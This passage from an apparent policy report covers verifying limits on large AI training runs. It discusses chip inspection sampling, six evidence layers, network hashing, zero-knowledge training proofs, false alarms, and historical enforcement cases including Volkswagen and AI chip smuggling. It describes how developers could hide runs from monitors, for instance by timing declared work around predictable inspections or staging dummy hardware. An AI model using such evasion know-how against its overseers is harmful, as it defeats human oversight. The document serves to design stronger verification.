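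### How many chips should inspectors examine?

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If a hidden run used a share *f* of the chips on the list, and inspectors examine *n* of them at random, the chance that they find at least one chip from the run is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If the run used 1% of the chips, 300 inspections would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one of them. This assumes that every chip is on the list and has a usable log. If only half of the run's chips had usable logs, the chance would fall to about 78%. If none of its chips were on the list, the chance would be zero, no matter how many others the inspectors examined.

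Deterring a developer may take far fewer inspections than showing that it has hidden nothing. The table uses the earlier example of a developer with $20 billion in turnover, which faces a maximum EU fine of $600 million. Its break-even chance of detection was about 3% for a notification duty and 33% for a licensing rule. The table assumes that a log proves the violation and that the developer pays the fine promptly.

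| Share of listed chips in the hidden run | Inspections needed to deter evasion of a notification duty | Inspections needed to deter evasion of a licensing rule | Inspections needed for a 95% chance of finding the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| 1% | 4 | 41 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 34 | 406 | 2,995 |

The 4% row matches the first section's example, in which a run used 4,000 of a cluster's 100,000 H100s. In that case, a regulator could make hiding the run unprofitable with ten inspections, if developers knew about the inspections in advance and believed the fine would follow.

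The EU's fine is too small to enforce a ban, however many chips inspectors examine. But inspections could help if a court can take everything a developer owns. The developer in the earlier example, with $3 billion in assets, would obey the ban only if the chance of detection exceeded 62.5%. If it used 1% of its chips for a hidden run, 98 chip inspections would raise the chance just above that level.

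In his estimates, Shavit allows for the possibility that an inspected chip has not saved a fingerprint recently. He assumes each chip saves one every ten days on average, and aims for a 90% chance of finding a run within a month of its end. For a threshold of about 10^25 FLOP, a company with 1,000 H100s would need seven inspections a year, and one with 100,000 would need 771. Strictly, these figures apply to runs of at least twice the threshold, because a fingerprint from early in a run does not show that the run later crossed the threshold.

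For a worldwide system covering ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency's 280 inspectors in 2021. The number of inspections would rise in proportion to the world's computing capacity if the threshold stayed the same. Ten million chips was more than five times the world's stock in 2022, but Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5–2 million H100s in 2024 alone.

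### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers. Each could in principle check both declared and undeclared work, so one layer could catch what another missed. Their working paper, which had not yet been formally peer reviewed, draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews.

| Layer | What inspectors observe | Whom or what they must trust | What stays unproved | Readiness |
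|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the models, data and code a chip used | The chip's designers and manufacturers | Work on chips without sound security features | Needs major research and perhaps new chips |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | The makers of the taps | Work that the tapped connections don't carry | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
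| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements, together with repeated samples of declared work | The sensors and separate secure computers | Runs smaller than the margin of error | Could work with existing chips, but needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees' reports | Employees' willingness to speak | Whether silence means compliance | Largely ready |
| Interviews | Employees' answers | Employees' knowledge and honesty | Whether the right people were asked | Largely ready |
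| National intelligence | Human sources and intercepted communications | The state that gathers the evidence | Anything its agencies missed | Already in use for other treaties |

Two independent layers that each miss 30% of hidden runs would together miss 9%. The layers can also reinforce each other, because a developer that interfered with its chips might need help from staff who could report it. But a developer will probably hide a run where detection is least likely. If inspectors would find 95% of hidden runs on declared clusters and 10% of those elsewhere, a developer with access to both would face a chance of detection closer to 10%, and spending more on inspecting the declared clusters would hardly change that.

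The sensor layer depends on compute accounting, in which a developer lists all the work its chips did and inspectors check that too little time remains for a hidden run. In the first section's example, ruling out a run of 10^25 FLOP on a cluster of 100,000 H100s meant accounting for all but 3% of its work over 90 days. Inspectors also have to allow for a hidden run that was more efficient than the declared work, since at 60% utilisation it would need only about 2% of the cluster's time. If inspectors could account for only 90% of the cluster's time, they could still rule out a run above roughly 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

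Baker and colleagues expect sensors to leave significant margins of error, so sensors are better suited to ruling out very large runs than runs near the EU threshold. Security features inside chips could be more precise, but their record is poor. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind.

Physical access can replace some of the missing technology. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in data centres and installing cameras to check that none leave. The paper also proposes limiting what the chips can do. For example, engineers could connect 128 chips at high speed but give the group only a slow link to the outside. The group could still answer users' queries but could not efficiently join a much larger training run. Inspectors would need to monitor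 the cables but would not need to see any code. The paper says this should require only minor changes to existing technology, but that most of the methods it reviews need years of research.

### Network records and cryptographic proofs

Two proposals from 2026 aim to reduce how much the parties must trust each other's equipment. In one of them, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe a device for the connections between a data centre and the outside world. It calculates hashes of the data passing through and sends only these to the inspectors, while the operator stores the data. Inspectors can later pick a hash and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which tests whether the declared work would have produced it.

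Optical splitters let the operator confirm that inspectors receive only hashes, and let inspectors check that the operator has not altered the hashes. Neither side therefore has to trust a processor that the other controls, but both have to monitor the building to make sure that no connection bypasses the device.

The device gives evidence about whether the results of undeclared work left the data centre, but it does not directly show whether the work took place. It does not cover undeclared data centres. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small engineering team, but the complete design still needs testing.

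In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose that developers prove mathematically that they carried out a run as declared. Developers would use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its data, the model's starting parameters and a description of the procedure. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results while an auditor's device records traffic between servers. The auditor then picks steps at random, and the developer has to prove that the declared procedure produced the results of those steps.

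The sampling works as it does for chips. If at least 1% of the values in a calculation are wrong and the auditor checks 4,605 values, the chance of missing every error is 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20. A developer could also commit to a maximum amount of compute, and each proof would then include a running total of compute used. This would be strong evidence that the reported compute was not understated, but it would not show that the developer's other chips were idle.

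Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their method would add 2–10% to the cost of a run like Llama 3.1 405B, or $2–10 million if the run cost $100 million. They expect a usable proof of concept in about 36 months, around mid-2029, but list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust a model's parameters. Nobody has yet done this in the way they propose for a model with even a million parameters. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models such as DeepSeek-V3 that use only some of their parameters for each token. The timetable looks optimistic for the methods that leading developers now use.

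### What a clean result supports

If inspectors examine 300 chips and find nothing wrong, they can say that a run using at least 1% of the listed chips would probably have left evidence in their sample. The probability that the developer is honest also depends on how likely a violation was beforehand, so inspectors can't put it at 95% from this result alone.

If the inspectors initially thought there was a 10% chance of such a run on the listed chips, a clean result should reduce it to

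(0.1 × 0.049) ÷ (0.1 × 0.049 + 0.9) ≈ 0.5%

Suppose they also thought there was a 5% chance of a hidden run on an undeclared cluster. Inspecting the listed chips gives them almost no evidence about such a run, so their estimate stays at about 5%. A hidden run is now about ten times as likely on the undeclared cluster as on the declared one, and further inspections of the listed chips would do little to reduce the total risk.

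Technical evidence can support a claim like "no run above this size took place on these clusters during this period", with a stated probability of error. It can't support "no run took place anywhere" unless inspectors also have good evidence that the list of clusters is complete. Even then, the claim would cover only runs above a certain size, because every method misses some small amount of work.

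For a European notification duty, the narrower statement may be enough, since the threat of penalties can reduce some of the remaining risk. It is less reassuring under a ban on a dangerous kind of model, because one run on an undeclared cluster could defeat the purpose of the ban.

### Confidentiality and security

Developers have good reason to worry about inspections, because a model's parameters and training methods are among their most valuable secrets, and a device that records traffic could also be used for spying or sabotage. Designers of inspection systems reply that inspectors don't need to see the secrets. In Shavit's scheme, the developer would hand over hashes first and reveal the underlying records only inside a secure cluster with no outside connection. Baker and colleagues suggest that such a cluster could be set up to release very little information, such as whether a model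 passed a test.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tried this approach in a pilot with Anthropic and the software organisation OpenMined, using existing security features in chips to run confidential safety tests. But the parties were cooperating, and Baker and colleagues doubt that current features would withstand a determined state.

To prevent sabotage, Baker and colleagues recommend that all parties use the same simple, public designs for monitoring devices, take random samples apart and keep the devices off the internet. Some proposed chips would also block prohibited work. This could stop a violation instead of only recording it, but whoever controlled the feature could disable a rival's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. They also acknowledge that verification without adequate limits could concentrate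 power and information in a few hands.

Cluster locations are less sensitive than models. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though each could have used the information to choose targets. Governments may therefore accept a register of clusters before they accept devices inside them.

### False alarms

Even if a check rarely makes mistakes, inspectors who repeat it often can wrongly suspect many honest developers. Suppose each inspection of an innocent chip has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, perhaps because a log is damaged. Over 300 inspections of an honest developer's chips, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%. If one developer in 100 is hiding a run, inspectors would wrongly suspect about 26 honest developers for each guilty one.

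Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors respond in stages, first asking for an explanation, then investigating the specific problem, and only later demanding more intrusive access or a temporary shutdown. If a second, independent check cleared 99% of the honest developers under suspicion, only about one honest developer in 400 would still be suspected. Responding in stages takes time. The delay matters little if the purpose is to fine a developer for a missed notification, but it could matter a great deal if a dangerous run is still under way.

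### Cost and the burden on small firms

The cost of technical checks depends on how precise the evidence has to be. Using one sensor for each AI chip would mean making and installing millions of devices, while using one for each server rack would be much cheaper but leave larger margins of error. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, according to Baker and colleagues. Shavit observes that developers would accept a 1% increase in training costs much more readily than a 20% increase. Shavit also notes that the strictest checks in arms control may make states less willing to comply.

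Designers of technical checks try to protect small firms by exempting them. Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, and Shavit's scheme leaves out personal computers. He would also like to exempt some chips for education and small research projects. But a relatively small company could still afford a run at the EU threshold and fall under the rules. It would need staff to handle inspections and secure storage for its records, and these costs would take up a larger share of its budget than of a large developer's. Regulators could spare such companies by checking only much larger runs, but they would then have no technical evidence about many of the runs that the AI Act requires developers to report.

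## What happened when other regulators relied on fines or required proof?

Rules on declaring training runs are too new to have much of a record, so the closest evidence comes from other fields where people gained by hiding what they did. But a treaty may perform well only because it deals with an easy problem, as Mitchell (2006) warns in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*. He notes that the ozone treaty was much easier to enforce than the endangered species treaty, because a limited number of factories made the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, while millions of people could trade in endangered species. Rules on very large training runs resemble the ozone treaty in this respect, because few companies can carry out such runs.

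### Oil tankers

After delivering its cargo, a tanker used to fill some of its empty tanks with seawater as ballast and wash out others. The water mixed with oil clinging to the tanks, and the captain pumped the mixture into the sea before reaching port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates that an average tanker lost 400 tons of oil per voyage this way, and that the whole industry lost a million tons or more a year.

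The international convention on pollution from ships, MARPOL, addressed oil pollution from tankers in two ways. One set of rules limited discharges. Within 50 miles of the coast, discharged water could leave no visible trace of oil. Farther out, a tanker could release at most 60 litres of oil per mile, and over a whole ballast voyage at most 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity, which is under seven tons for a 100,000-ton tanker. Aircraft and naval patrols looked for violations of the first two limits, but if a ship broke the 60-litre limit, only the country where it was registered could prosecute. Inspectors could detect a violation of the third limit when a tanker arrived to load with suspiciously clean tanks, but this depended on the oil-exporting states.

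The other set of rules required large tankers to have, depending on their age, separate ballast tanks, which keep seawater away from the oil, or a system for washing tanks with crude oil instead of water, or both. Separate tanks added about $5 million to the cost of a ship and $1,500 to each voyage, with no economic benefit to the owner. By contrast, a crew that handled its oil carefully enough to meet the discharge limits could save $17,000 per voyage.

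On these figures, one would expect owners to obey the discharge limits and resist the equipment rules. Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found that compliance with the equipment rules was dramatically higher. Both sets of rules covered the same countries over the same period, and both gave the industry strong economic reasons to cheat, so he attributes the difference to how the rules worked. (The $17,000 saving may have been a weak incentive because the oil often belonged to an oil company, not to the independent shipowner who had to recover it.)

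A captain could break the discharge limits in a few hours at sea, on any voyage. But an owner who wanted to leave out a ballast tank needed a shipyard's help, and inspectors in every port could see that the tank was missing for as long as the ship sailed. Port authorities could also detain the ship until the owner fixed the problem, which cost the owner money immediately and didn't require a foreign court to impose a fine.

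Equipment rules work less well when the crew has to operate the equipment. A crew cannot easily remove a ship's ballast tanks between inspections, but it can bypass the oily water separator at any time. In *Oily Water Pollution Prosecutions Continue*, the law firm Blank Rome describes a bulk carrier whose crew discharged oily bilge water without putting it through the separator, then kept false records. The shipping company agreed to a $1.1 million fine. The OECD cites a study finding that ships' illegal routine discharges each year equalled more than eight Exxon Valdez spills.

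Some proposed checks on AI chips are like the ballast tanks. One proposal in the previous section would connect chips in small groups with only slow links between them, so the owner would have to rebuild the cluster to use it for a large training run. Software that logs a chip's work is more like the separator, because the owner may find a way around it. The comparison fails for undeclared clusters, because a tanker has to enter ports, where inspectors can see it, while a secret data centre never has to come to an inspector.

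### Income tax in Denmark

In Denmark, employers, banks and other third parties report most income directly to the tax authority, and taxpayers report the rest themselves. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) analysed an experiment with more than 40,000 of these taxpayers in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*. The authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the others. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The audits showed how much people evaded, and the researchers could test whether an earlier audit or a letter changed what people declared.

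An earlier version of the paper, also titled *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, reports an evasion rate of 0.3% for income that third parties reported and 37% for income that taxpayers reported themselves. About 95% of all income came with a third-party report, so the overall evasion rate was roughly

0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 37% ≈ 2.1%

Nearly nine-tenths of the evasion therefore came from a twentieth of the income.

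The experiment also provides evidence for deterrence. Earlier audits and threatening letters both led people to declare more self-reported income. Neither changed how much third-party-reported income people declared, presumably because they were already declaring almost all of it.

The gap between 0.3% and 37% is less certain than the effect of the letters, because the authority randomised audits and letters, not the type of income. People who choose work that lets them report their own income may be more willing to cheat, though it is hard to explain a more than hundredfold difference by that alone. Auditors also probably missed some cash payments, so the true evasion rate for self-reported income may be above 37%.

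The closest equivalent for AI would be a rule that cloud companies and chip sellers report large customers to the regulator, even when no one suspects a violation. A developer that rents its chips would then be like an employee whose wages the tax authority already knows, while one that trains in its own data centre would be like a shopkeeper paid in cash. However, a large employer that agreed with its staff to understate wages would have to trust many people to keep quiet, whereas a cloud company that owns part of a developer may need to involve only a few managers.

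### Price-fixing cartels

The strongest evidence for deterrence comes from enforcement against cartels. Companies that secretly agree on prices can earn large profits, and their customers may never notice. In 1993 the US Justice Department expanded its leniency programme, which grants immunity to the first cartel member that confesses and cooperates. The other members can still be prosecuted, so each has a reason to confess first.

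Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so researchers infer their number from those that authorities find. Suppose ten cartels form each year, authorities discover 10% of existing cartels each year, and cartels end only when discovered. The number of active cartels will settle at 100, with ten forming and ten ending each year. If leniency raises the discovery rate to 16%, authorities will at first find about 16 a year. As the number of active cartels shrinks, discoveries will fall until they match the number of new cartels, which is ten a year if leniency deters none and five if it deters half.

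A jump in discoveries followed by a fall below the old level would therefore suggest that authorities were finding more cartels and that fewer were forming. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) applied a more sophisticated model to all US indictments and similar charges over 20 years. The results are consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence.

Other research is less encouraging. Steffen Brenner (2009) found no evidence that the European Commission's 1996 leniency programme made collusion harder, although his data ended in 2003, soon after the Commission substantially revised the programme. Leslie Marx and colleagues (2015) estimated that 80–90% of applications to the US programme arrived after the Justice Department had opened an investigation. Companies seem to confess mainly when they fear the authorities will catch them anyway. Leniency can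 therefore make an existing threat more effective, but a regulator that never detects violations itself should not expect many confessions.

A developer that hides a training run on its own chips has no business partner that could report it. Leniency could work better if the run depended on other companies, such as a chip broker, a data-centre landlord or several cloud providers. A regulator could offer immunity to the first of them to come forward. Each would have its own lawyers and might prefer immunity to protecting a customer.

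### Volkswagen's emissions software

Customers and regulators had misleading test results for Volkswagen's diesel cars. US law limited the nitrogen oxides that a car could emit, and laboratories checked this by running the car on rollers through a standard driving pattern. Volkswagen's software recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and made the pollution controls work fully only during the test. This let the company sell cars with good performance and fuel economy that appeared to meet strict limits.

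The deception began with cars from the 2009 model year. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars, using portable equipment as they drove through cities, over mountains and along motorways. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit on the road as well.

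These results, published in May 2014, showed that something was wrong but did not establish that Volkswagen had cheated. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California regulators tested the updated cars and still found excessive emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after US regulators refused to approve its next diesel models without an explanation for the emissions. The threat of losing future sales had an immediate effect, whereas a fine would have required regulators to prove a violation first.

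About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. Volkswagen has put the total cost of the scandal at more than €30 billion, including fines, compensation and repairs. In 2017, it agreed to pay a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion in the United States.

This was easily enough to deter a company that had expected it. Suppose cheating saved Volkswagen €500 per car, an invented figure. The total gain would be €5.5 billion, and cheating would lose money on average if the chance of detection were above about 18%. The company presumably thought discovery was less likely than that, or expected a much smaller penalty. Earlier cases gave it some reason to expect a smaller one. In 1998, makers of heavy diesel engines settled US allegations about similar software for civil penalties of about $83 million and other commitments worth roughly $1 billion.

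Outsiders can't test a hidden training run the way anyone could buy a Volkswagen and test it on a road. They can examine a released model, but the developer can explain away good scores more easily than Volkswagen could explain emissions 35 times the legal limit. A closer parallel is a developer that knows when and how inspectors will check its declared cluster. It could schedule ordinary work for those hours and resume the hidden run afterwards. Inspectors would need to make unannounced measurements with equipment the developer doesn't control.

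### AI chips smuggled to China

American export controls are the closest comparison because they cover the same chips that a hidden run would use. Since October 2022, US companies have needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 paper from the American think tank CNAS, reports a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for restricted chips. The listings implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, but the paper warns that this information is patchy and probably unreliable.

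*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate. It puts the computing capacity smuggled to China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's stock of AI computing power and a third of China's. The 4,000-chip cluster in the first section's example would need 0.6% of the smuggled capacity.

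Epoch AI combined two methods. In the first, it listed publicly reported cases, covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. In the second, it estimated how many vendors sold smuggled chips in China and how much each sold. The first method depends heavily on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI based this partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, including the 33% estimate discussed earlier, so the one-quarter figure is not independent evidence of how often authorities catch smugglers.

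Trade records provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it. As with Denmark's third-party reports, the check works because someone who falsifies one set of records may not control the other.

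#### Prosecutions and faked inspections

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro, a maker of AI servers, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, later pleaded guilty, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The company's co-founder pleaded not guilty. Super Micro is not a defendant and said the case had not affected its business operations.

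The indictment alleges that the accused deceived inspectors. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers at a buyer's premises, but prosecutors say these were non-working dummies standing in for real servers that had already gone to China. Sun and others allegedly used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department. Inspectors could have exposed the dummies by switching the servers on and checking each chip's identity electronically.

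In another large case, authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company, in October 2026 on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* says he could face more than 20 years in prison. Prosecutors say he sent the servers through Malaysia and Singapore, where buyers did not need a licence, and gave manufacturers false documents about the servers' destination.

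The fines for smuggling chips may not outweigh the profits. Epoch AI says smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so someone who buys $100 million of servers could earn $50–100 million before expenses. US export law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, or $200 million in this case. Even if the smuggler could pay in full, the chance of being fined would have to be 25–50% for the expected fine to equal the profit. Epoch AI assumes that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, and prosecutors will not prove every case.

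Prison is a stronger threat to the individuals involved, but prosecution may be slow. The Super Micro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, and the court will sentence Sun in September 2027. US authorities also have little power over buyers and dealers in China, where selling restricted chips is legal, according to Epoch AI.

None of this proves that penalties have failed. Epoch AI's estimates imply that smuggling roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, but tighter controls had also increased the rewards for smuggling. The largest prosecutions came in 2026, so figures that stop at the end of 2025 cannot show whether those prosecutions deterred anyone. Researchers also cannot observe the smuggling that existing penalties prevented.

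#### Legal ways to use the same chips

A Chinese company can train a large model without smuggling chips by renting time on chips in another country. US rules generally allow this, subject to sanctions screening and restrictions on how customers use the chips. Epoch AI excludes these rentals from its smuggling estimate. China can also buy some American chips legally. Since January 2026, the US has considered case by case whether to license exports of Nvidia's H200, a more capable version of the H100. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this rule could permit exports of up to one million chips.

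Smuggling chips and failing to report a training run are separate violations. A developer can break a reporting rule while using legally rented chips, and one who declares a run on smuggled chips might not break that rule. A foreign cloud company has records of who rented its chips, but someone who builds a cluster from smuggled chips may leave no record with any supplier that a regulator can question.

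Ownership can make it hard to tell legal chip exports from illegal ones. In November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries would need a licence unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. Later that month, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reported that a CBS News investigation had found some Chinese-owned companies based in the US had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. A rule based on headquarters may therefore fail to identify who ultimately controls the chips.

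### When fines were enough and when regulators needed proof

Several of these cases combined penalties with proof. Port authorities could detain tankers that lacked the required equipment, and Danish taxpayers faced penalties if their declarations contradicted their employers' reports. Cartel leniency works by producing evidence. The cases differ most in whether the evidence comes from someone the violator doesn't control. The table applies this distinction to the four ways of hiding a training run.

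| How the developer hides the run | Closest comparison | What helped there | What an AI regulator would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understates its compute | Self-reported income | Reports from employers and banks | Reports from cloud companies, or meters in data centres that developers own |
| Splits it between suppliers | Cartels | Immunity for the first member to confess | Immunity for suppliers, and enough investigations to make them nervous |
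| Disguises it on a declared cluster | Volkswagen | Road tests outside the company's control | Unannounced measurements with independent equipment |
| Uses an undeclared cluster | Chip smuggling | Investigations and mismatched trade records | Records that follow chips from the factory to their current owner |

Fines worked best when violators depended on partners who might betray them, or believed that an audit was likely. They also suit violations whose harm a court can repair or compensate. Volkswagen could buy back cars and pay their owners, and a cartel's customers can recover some of what they overpaid. A missed notification about an ordinary model can also be repaired, because the developer can submit the information later.

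Fines were a weak deterrent for the discharge limits because violations were quick, happened far from witnesses and often came under a distant court's jurisdiction. Chip smuggling also involves large profits and participants whom the enforcing country can't reach. In such conditions, regulators did better when they made compliance visible or removed the opportunity to cheat, as the ballast tanks did. But Volkswagen and the dummy servers show that a required test can create false confidence if the company can predict it or stage the result. A poor check may even be worse than none, because inspectors who believe they have counted 2,107 servers have no reason to keep looking for the real ones.

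## Do penalties work against governments and the developers they back?

A fine works only if an authority can find a hidden run, prove who was responsible and collect the money. When a government runs or protects the project, it may control all three steps. It can exempt the project from the reporting law, pay the developer's fines, classify the records and imprison anyone who talks.

### How a government can shield a run

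The simplest method is a legal exemption. Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that an organisation sells or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as army laboratories. The text mentions systems rather than models, but a model that a defence ministry commissions and uses only in such systems would probably escape the duty to notify as well. This is another way a run can lawfully be missing from the Commission's files, but the duty applies if the developer also sells the model to civilian customers in the EU.

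Fining a public body mostly moves money from one public account to another. The Act lets each member state decide how far to fine its own authorities, and it caps fines on the EU's own institutions at €1.5 million.

A government can also reimburse a private developer for fines. Suppose the developer with $20 billion in turnover faces the EU's maximum fine of $600 million, and its government secretly promises to pay 90% of it, leaving the developer to pay $60 million. The chance of detection needed to deter it from evading a notification duty then rises from 3% to 33%, and even certain detection would not deter it from evading a licensing rule. If the government also pays for the chips, the developer may risk almost nothing.

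Governments have protected companies in this way before. After the September 11 attacks, American telephone companies helped the National Security Agency intercept communications without warrants. Customers filed dozens of lawsuits, but in 2008 Congress gave the companies retroactive immunity, and the courts dismissed the cases.

Secrecy laws can make informing a crime. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, described its weapons work to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. Rewards like the SEC's depend on a government that wants to hear from informants.

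### Who can still be fined?

A state laboratory is the hardest developer to deter with penalties. It has no shareholders or customers to lose, and foreign courts generally cannot seize property that another state uses for government purposes, so only other states can penalize it.

The owners and managers of a company protected by its government may fear punishment, but their home regulator will act only if that government allows it. Foreign prosecutors can threaten executives who travel abroad, though the home government may retaliate. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States, which accused her of fraud connected with business in Iran. China detained two Canadians days later. All three went home in September 2021, after Meng reached an agreement with American prosecutors.

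A company with assets or customers abroad is easier to punish, even if its own government supports it. A fine can cost it no more than the assets a foreign court can reach plus the business it would lose by refusing to pay. If the developer in the example keeps $400 million within reach of EU authorities and doesn't mind losing the European market, the $600 million fine would cost it only $400 million. The break-even chance for a licensing rule then rises from 33% to 50%.

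The case of the Chinese telecoms company ZTE shows that market exclusion can hurt a company more than a fine. In 2017 ZTE agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion for illegally shipping American technology to Iran and North Korea. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department concluded that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff involved, and barred American firms from supplying it. Within weeks, ZTE said that its main operations had stopped. But Xi Jinping raised the matter with President Trump, and in July the United States lifted the ban in return for another $1 billion, a $400 million deposit and new management. A developer that depends on foreign chips or cloud services would be vulnerable to the same kind of ban, and its government could also bargain to have it lifted.

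### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It prohibits states from developing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it doesn't provide for inspectors or routine checks. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded its own bioweapons programme at about the time it joined. In 1973–74 it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to do civilian work on drugs and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the wider programme.

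The first strong sign came in April 1979, when anthrax spores accidentally escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation in 1980, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this credible. The security services confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists hid tissue samples that later showed the victims had inhaled the spores.

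Better evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991 and saw much that civilian research could not explain, but their Soviet hosts continued to deny the programme. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and the military's responsibility for the outbreak. Russia never opened its military laboratories to the United States or Britain.

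The programme therefore ran for more than 14 years under the treaty before an insider described it in detail to the West. Many people were involved, but secrecy, divided work and fear of punishment had discouraged them from reporting it earlier. The proof led to no formal penalty. Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev mostly in private, partly because they wanted his cooperation on other matters. Some Soviet officials had assumed that the Americans were cheating, and without inspections nobody could show them otherwise.

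### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and under the treaty the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected the nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. However, the inspections concentrated on whether declared nuclear material was still where it should be. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

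The secret programme came to light because Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991, the Security Council required Iraq to reveal its nuclear work and admit inspectors to any site. Iraq at first denied having an enrichment programme. An Iraqi defector and American satellite images led inspectors to equipment that Iraq was moving between sites. On 28 June they photographed lorries carrying large magnets for enriching uranium, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme in July. In 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected, Iraq disclosed more, including a 1990 plan to make a bomb quickly from reactor fuel that the IAEA had been monitoring.

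The IAEA responded by changing what inspectors looked for. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which states can accept on top of ordinary inspections. Those that do must declare much more, including uranium mines, fuel research without nuclear material, every building on a nuclear site and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit many places at 24 hours' notice and take samples to look for traces of undeclared work. The IAEA compares the declarations and inspection results with satellite images, trade data and scientific publications. For some states, it can then conclude that it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force.

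An AI treaty could copy the method by requiring states to declare chip purchases, large electricity connections and data-centre construction, and having inspectors look for inconsistencies. But a training run leaves little on the chips once the operator has deleted its logs, whereas enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find years later. The protocol also depends on consent, and Iran stopped applying it in February 2021.

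### How large a data centre could a state hide?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre can be before outsiders can no longer find it. The paper divides enforcement of an AI treaty into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones, and concludes that the search for hidden chips is likely to fail first as the prohibited amount of compute falls.

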